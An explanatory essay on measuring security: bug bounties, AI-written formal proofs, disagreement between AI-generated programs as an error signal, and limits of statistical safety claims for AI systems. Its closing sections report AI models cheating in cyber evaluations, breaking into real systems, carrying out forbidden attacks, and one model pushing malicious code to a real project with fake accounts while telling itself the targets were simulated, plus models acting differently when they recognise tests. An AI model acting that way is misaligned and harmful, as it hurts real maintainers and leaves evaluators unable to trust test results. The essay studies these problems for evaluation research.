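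Böhme instead proposes measuring security by what a successful attack costs. His example is a phone maker that has spent two decades responding to jailbreaks, which remove the restrictions on a phone. A few years ago, being able to read and write the memory of the operating system's core was enough for a jailbreak. Now an attacker with that access still has about a year's work to do. A bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting flaws, can put a price on an attack. Böhme reasons that if nobody claims the bounty, a successful attack costs at least the amount offered.

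He also wants defenders to learn more from successful attacks by finding out exactly why each existing tool missed the attack, then extending the tool to catch the most general form of it. He expects that defences improved this way could approach a point where nobody can find another flaw at reasonable cost. This advice is practical, but it doesn't estimate how close a system is to that point, and an unclaimed bounty may mean only that few people looked. Prices also become outdated. By April 2026, the blogger kirancodes described the cost of finding security bugs as collapsing because of AI agents, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

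### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

A supporter of formal verification can accept that no proof makes a system secure in every respect. A proof still rules out a stated kind of failure for every input in the model, however much an attacker spends, and gives defenders a list of assumptions to examine. When researchers discover a new property that matters, defenders can add it to the specification.

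Cost used to be the main obstacle to formal verification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make proof much cheaper. He reasoned that a language model can invent nonsense without doing harm, because a small program called a proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, wrote that verified code was still so expensive to write in May 2026 that companies rarely used it in production.

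The largest result so far came that October. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and finished the work in a few weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

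These proofs can be compared unusually closely with fuzzing, because both address much the same failures through the same entry points. According to Böhme's 2019 paper, OSS-Fuzz ran about 200 billion inputs a day on a widely used library. If those inputs were independent, one day without a crash would put the crash rate below 2.3 · 10⁻¹¹ per input at 99% confidence. Yet Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an exploitable memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A low estimate of the crash rate could still have been correct, because fuzzing may trigger these bugs extremely rarely.

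In 2019 Böhme objected to keeping formal guarantees "at an impractical cost", but for libraries like these that objection is now much weaker. His complaint about unknown losses is also much weaker, because a checked proof rules out every violation of its stated property within the model. Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs, although Claude could not prove some targets.

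### The assumptions that remain

Proofs now take less effort, which has also narrowed the gap between models and real systems. Böhme attributes 72% of exploits used in real attacks to undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, which has no defined meaning in C. He places undefined behaviour in the gap between source code and the compiled program. Claude's proofs are about compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

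The proofs assume a model of the Linux system and of a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled files from the ones Claude verified. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for the more widely used x86 processors. It covers a Linux process from start to finish, and experts guided the AI models that helped produce it. But a proof that assumes the x86 processor works correctly would not have revealed Zenbleed.

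The experiment by kirancodes shows how faults can survive outside the verified part of a program. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in the Lean proof language that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent then ran 105.8 million fuzzing tests on it and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The runtime added 24 bytes to a requested size close to 2⁶⁴, and the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime set aside only 23 bytes for a much larger read. Fuzzing found this error because it ran the real runtime, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

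Even the proof checker can contain bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's checker, and that in August 2026 its developers investigated bugs that could make it accept invalid proofs. Kleppmann was therefore too confident that an invalid proof could hardly get past such a program. Claude has since written a new checker and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. A second version runs on a different compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both versions would share a bug. His judgement is reasonable, but it is an estimate of likelihood, which fits Böhme's view that security is ultimately empirical.

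Proving a program correct also requires specifying what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI can write much of the proof. Specification is easiest when a trusted reference exists. For Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 formal statements from a textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct, 97% of them without help. The developers could generate the specifications automatically because each translation only had to match its original. They estimate that the verification alone would have taken people about two and a half person-years.

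Most software has no such reference. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break rules the developers never wrote down. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect, so a program proven never to crash can still give one customer access to another's account. Sampling billions of real requests would not reveal such a bug either, unless someone had written a check for it.

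## AI-generated code and AI systems, 2025–2026

A developer who asks a language model for a program usually has no trusted version to check it against. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) suggest asking the model for the same program several times and comparing how the resulting programs behave. Böhme, one of the paper's four authors, devoted part of his 2026 keynote to it.

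### What disagreement proves

A model may write a different program each time, so Valentin and colleagues treat the program as a random draw from everything the model might write for a given description. They assume that a correct reference program exists, even though nobody has it, and define two probabilities:

- Pointwise error (E): the probability that a newly generated program and the reference give different outputs on a random input.
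- Incoherence (I): the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input.

Estimating the error requires the reference, but anyone who can run the programs can estimate the incoherence. If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them must differ from the reference. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the probability that the first program is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Each of these equals E, so

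I ≤ 2E

Suppose a client wants a function that returns the middle value of a list of numbers. A list of four numbers has two middle values. The model averages them in 70% of the programs it writes and returns the smaller one in the other 30%. The probability that two random programs follow different rules is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If those rules produce different answers on half of the test lists, the incoherence is 0.21, so the error must be at least half that, 0.105. The true error is 0.15 if the client wanted the average and 0.35 if she wanted the smaller number. If the model always averaged, the incoherence would be zero, but a client who wanted the smaller number would still get wrong answers on half of her lists.

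To look for disagreement, a tester generates two programs and one input, compares the outputs, and repeats until they differ. If N trials show no difference, the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound applies. With confidence 1 − δ, the incoherence is at most ε, provided that

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

For δ = ε = 0.01, this takes 459 trials, or 918 generated programs. Programs from a commercial model cost money, so Valentin and colleagues generated only ten per task and drew their pairs from those. The bound therefore applies to those ten programs, which may not represent the model. If the model makes a certain mistake in 5% of its programs, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten contains it.

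### Sixteen models on two benchmarks

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on 426 tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, two collections of short Python exercises with reference programs. For each task, they ran the generated programs on 1,000 inputs that a fuzzer produced by altering the benchmark's test inputs. Among tasks where the reference program exposed an error, the generated programs disagreed with one another on an average of 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval across the models. For GPT-4o, generating 50 programs per task instead of ten raised this detection rate from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval. The paper's introduction reports a gain of eight percentage points.

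The abstract describes these results as identifying two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the two-thirds refers to tasks, not individual programs. If ten programs written for the same task give different outputs for the same input, the developer knows that at least one is wrong but still has to find out which.

How much she can conclude when they all agree depends on the model, as these HumanEval results show:

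| Model | Average error | Faulty tasks detected | Average error where programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 28% | 5.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

When the small Llama model's programs for a task agreed, the average error was about an eighth of its usual level. With Claude 4 Opus, agreement was almost no evidence of correctness. Accuracy alone does not explain the difference, since DeepSeek's model made about as few errors as the two Claude models and its programs still disagreed on most faulty tasks. The Claude models were much more consistent from one attempt to the next, with an incoherence of 0.7% for Opus compared with 3.6% for DeepSeek's model.

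All 16 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and HumanEval from 2021, so the averages are a poor guide to current models. He, Sharma and David (2026) test somewhat newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They also measure how far the outputs differ, so that a small numerical discrepancy counts for less than a completely different answer. They report that this measure predicts correctness well on four benchmarks in Python, Java and C++. The result supports the idea that disagreement is informative, although predicting correctness well does not provide a guarantee.

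### Shared mistakes

In July 2026, Richter and Papadakis tested the method's weak point more directly in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They counted the tasks on which a model wrote ten programs that behaved identically but were all wrong. Across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, this happened on 10 to 16% of MBPP tasks and about 3% of HumanEval tasks. It happened on 18 to 32% of 182 newer and harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench.

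One MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Most programmers would probably have made the same choice. Some of these shared mistakes are therefore faults in the description, and comparing programs would not reveal what its writer meant. When Richter and Papadakis used deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of the MBPP descriptions, between 23% and 55% of tasks produced ten identical wrong programs.

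They also simulated a remedy, in which the model asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree and then tries again. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%. But the share of tasks on which its programs agreed but were wrong also rose, from 23.0% to 48.7%, so comparing programs could detect practically none of the remaining failures.

Generating more programs helps a little. For GPT-4.1-mini, going from ten to 25 reduced the unanimous failures on MBPP from 11.1% to 8.5% of tasks, but made no difference on HumanEval. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 programs per task to be 95% confident that the chance of a different behaviour is below 1%. For the 378 MBPP tasks they used, that would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about a dollar per function. They consider this prohibitive across thousands of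 functions, but the maker of a medical device could easily afford it for the critical ones. More seriously, 300 matching programs can still share a mistake.

Choosing the most common answer can even make matters worse. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (November 2025) gives an example in which most of the sampled programs contained the same error, so a vote rejected the correct program. In another example, a model wrote a program and, separately, a condition that the program's output should satisfy, and both contained the same misunderstanding. Programs with different source code can also fail on the same tasks. *More Programs or More Rolls* (2026) compares generated programs that direct a language model as it writes database queries. All of them differed in their code, but 21 of 66 pairs got exactly the same tasks right and wrong.

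A developer could instead compare programs from two different models. By the same proof, the probability that the programs disagree is at most the sum of the two models' errors. The comparison would catch mistakes that only one model makes, but models from different companies may misread an ambiguous description in the same way. Experiments that sample one model at a time cannot measure how often this happens.

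Valentin and colleagues also report that their method never produces false positives. This follows from the theorem, but only because they assume that each input has exactly one correct output. If a client asks for overdue invoices without specifying the order, two correct programs may return them in different orders. The method would report an error, and by the paper's definition at least one of the programs would be wrong. The fuzzer may also create inputs that the description was never meant to cover, such as an empty list, and a disagreement on those inputs may not matter.

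Incoherence therefore works best as an easily obtained warning. In his keynote, Böhme proposes estimating it with his earlier statistical framework. This could help a tester judge how many different behaviours ten programs have missed, but not which of those behaviours the client wanted.

### What a ranking leaves out

Valentin and colleagues suggest also using incoherence to compare models without writing reference programs. They ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with a detected error, and again by the share with a detected disagreement. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that ranking by disagreement can reliably replace ranking by error.

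Böhme had given reasons for caution in a talk to software testing researchers that same year. *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress* (Böhme, 2025) discusses a study in which he and two Google researchers ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs. They repeated each 23-hour campaign 20 times, using about 13 years of processor time. Code coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but the fuzzer that covered the most code did not necessarily find the most bugs. Even where two fuzzers showed statistically significant differences in both coverage and bugs found, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10 to 15% of programs.

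The talk also covers how researchers run such comparisons. One review found problems in the evaluations of all 32 fuzzing papers it examined. Another looked at 150 papers, tried to reproduce the results of eight, and could not fully confirm their claims.

Incoherence does better than code coverage here, because the 0.92 and 0.94 already measure agreement between rankings. But they cover 16 models of very different quality, and individual models can be far out of place. Ordering the MBPP results by average values instead gives Llama 4 Maverick the third-lowest incoherence but only the eleventh-lowest error. A developer could also easily improve a model's incoherence score by training it to repeat itself or by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary. For GPT-4o, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the share of faulty MBPP tasks detected from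 81% to 54%.

A ranking based on reference programs also has limits. A score of 95% on a fixed set of exercises does not imply a 5% failure rate in practice, because the exercises are not a random sample of the tasks developers give the model.

### From programs to neural networks

In his 2019 paper on Monte Carlo program analysis, Böhme included "a trained neural network" among the programs his method could cover. The method only counts how many runs have a certain property, so it applies whether a person wrote the program's rules or a computer learned them from data. He mentioned neural networks to describe the method's scope, and his evaluation used simulations of the statistics. The discussion of AI assistants and agents below extends his reasoning.

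Böhme's later work with Lee on unseen behaviours addresses machine learning directly. A classifier cannot be expected to recognise a kind of object that was missing from its training data, and the Good–Turing estimator gives the probability of meeting one. For example, if 10,000 randomly collected photographs of road signs include 30 types of sign that appear only once, about 0.3% of future photographs should show a type that is not in the collection. A developer can use this estimate to decide whether to collect more photographs, but not to predict how often the classifier will misread types of sign it has already seen. Lee and Böhme's improved estimators had a mean squared error about 20% lower than Good–Turing's.

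For an AI assistant, the simplest guarantee would come from the zero-failure bound. If a company reviewed a million randomly chosen conversations and found no dangerous answers, it could state with 99% confidence that fewer than 4.6 conversations per million contain one. This requires a reliable way to recognise dangerous answers. If reviewers noticed only half of them, the bound would rise to 9.2 per million, and if they never noticed a certain kind, the review would provide no information about how often that kind occurs.

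Reviewers sometimes miss things. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its list of publications. An automatic scorer that checks only the final answer could count a run that involved cheating as a success. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

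The second requirement is a stable pattern of use. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The rate within those tests must have been far higher, and adding more transcripts of harmless work would have lowered the overall rate further.

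Automated driving already faces this problem. In *What constitutes a viable statistical guarantee*, Fränzle points out that engineers only partly understand why systems fail when they detect objects or interpret what people intend to do, so they cannot easily model the dangerous conditions and analyse them formally. He questions whether extensive physical or simulated testing is really a simple alternative. A million kilometres on dry roads would support a claim about dry roads, but to extend it to snow, the engineers would need to know that snow matters, which is the kind of understanding they hoped to do without.

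AI systems also change between versions, so a clean record for one version does not automatically apply to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulated tests at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough, much as Böhme wanted for fuzzing in 2018. It can save a lot of computing time, but even a precise estimate applies only to the version and tasks tested.

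### Models that recognise tests

A model must also behave in use as it did in the tests. An image library normally processes a file the same way whether a fuzzer or a user supplied it, but a language model can often recognise a test and may act differently as a result.

AISI (2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this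 exercise was probably between 11% and 35%. This estimate is useful for assessing the model without safeguards, but it does not give a rate for ordinary customers who use it with safeguards on.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise in simulation for AISI, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently concluded in its written reasoning, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is a simulation. This is sensible, because an evaluator who discarded those runs would also have discarded the attack on the real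 project.

The opposite error is also possible, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. Newer Claude models did behave better in this scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Either could explain fewer attacks in tests, but only improved training gives a reason to expect fewer attacks in real use.

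Anthropic measures its models' awareness of being tested. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

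Larger samples would not solve this. Suppose an evaluator had a million test conversations without a failure and threw out the 43% in which the model had reacted to being tested. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 4.6 to 8.1 per million. But the remaining conversations might be the routine ones, which contained little opportunity for the model to do harm and no sign of a test.

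Böhme's 2019 method partly avoids the problem because it samples real use. The company would not have to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests, but it would still need a reliable judge and a stable pattern of use. However, any failure counted this way has already affected someone. That may be acceptable when measuring how often an assistant quotes the wrong price, but not when measuring how often an agent attacks other people's software.
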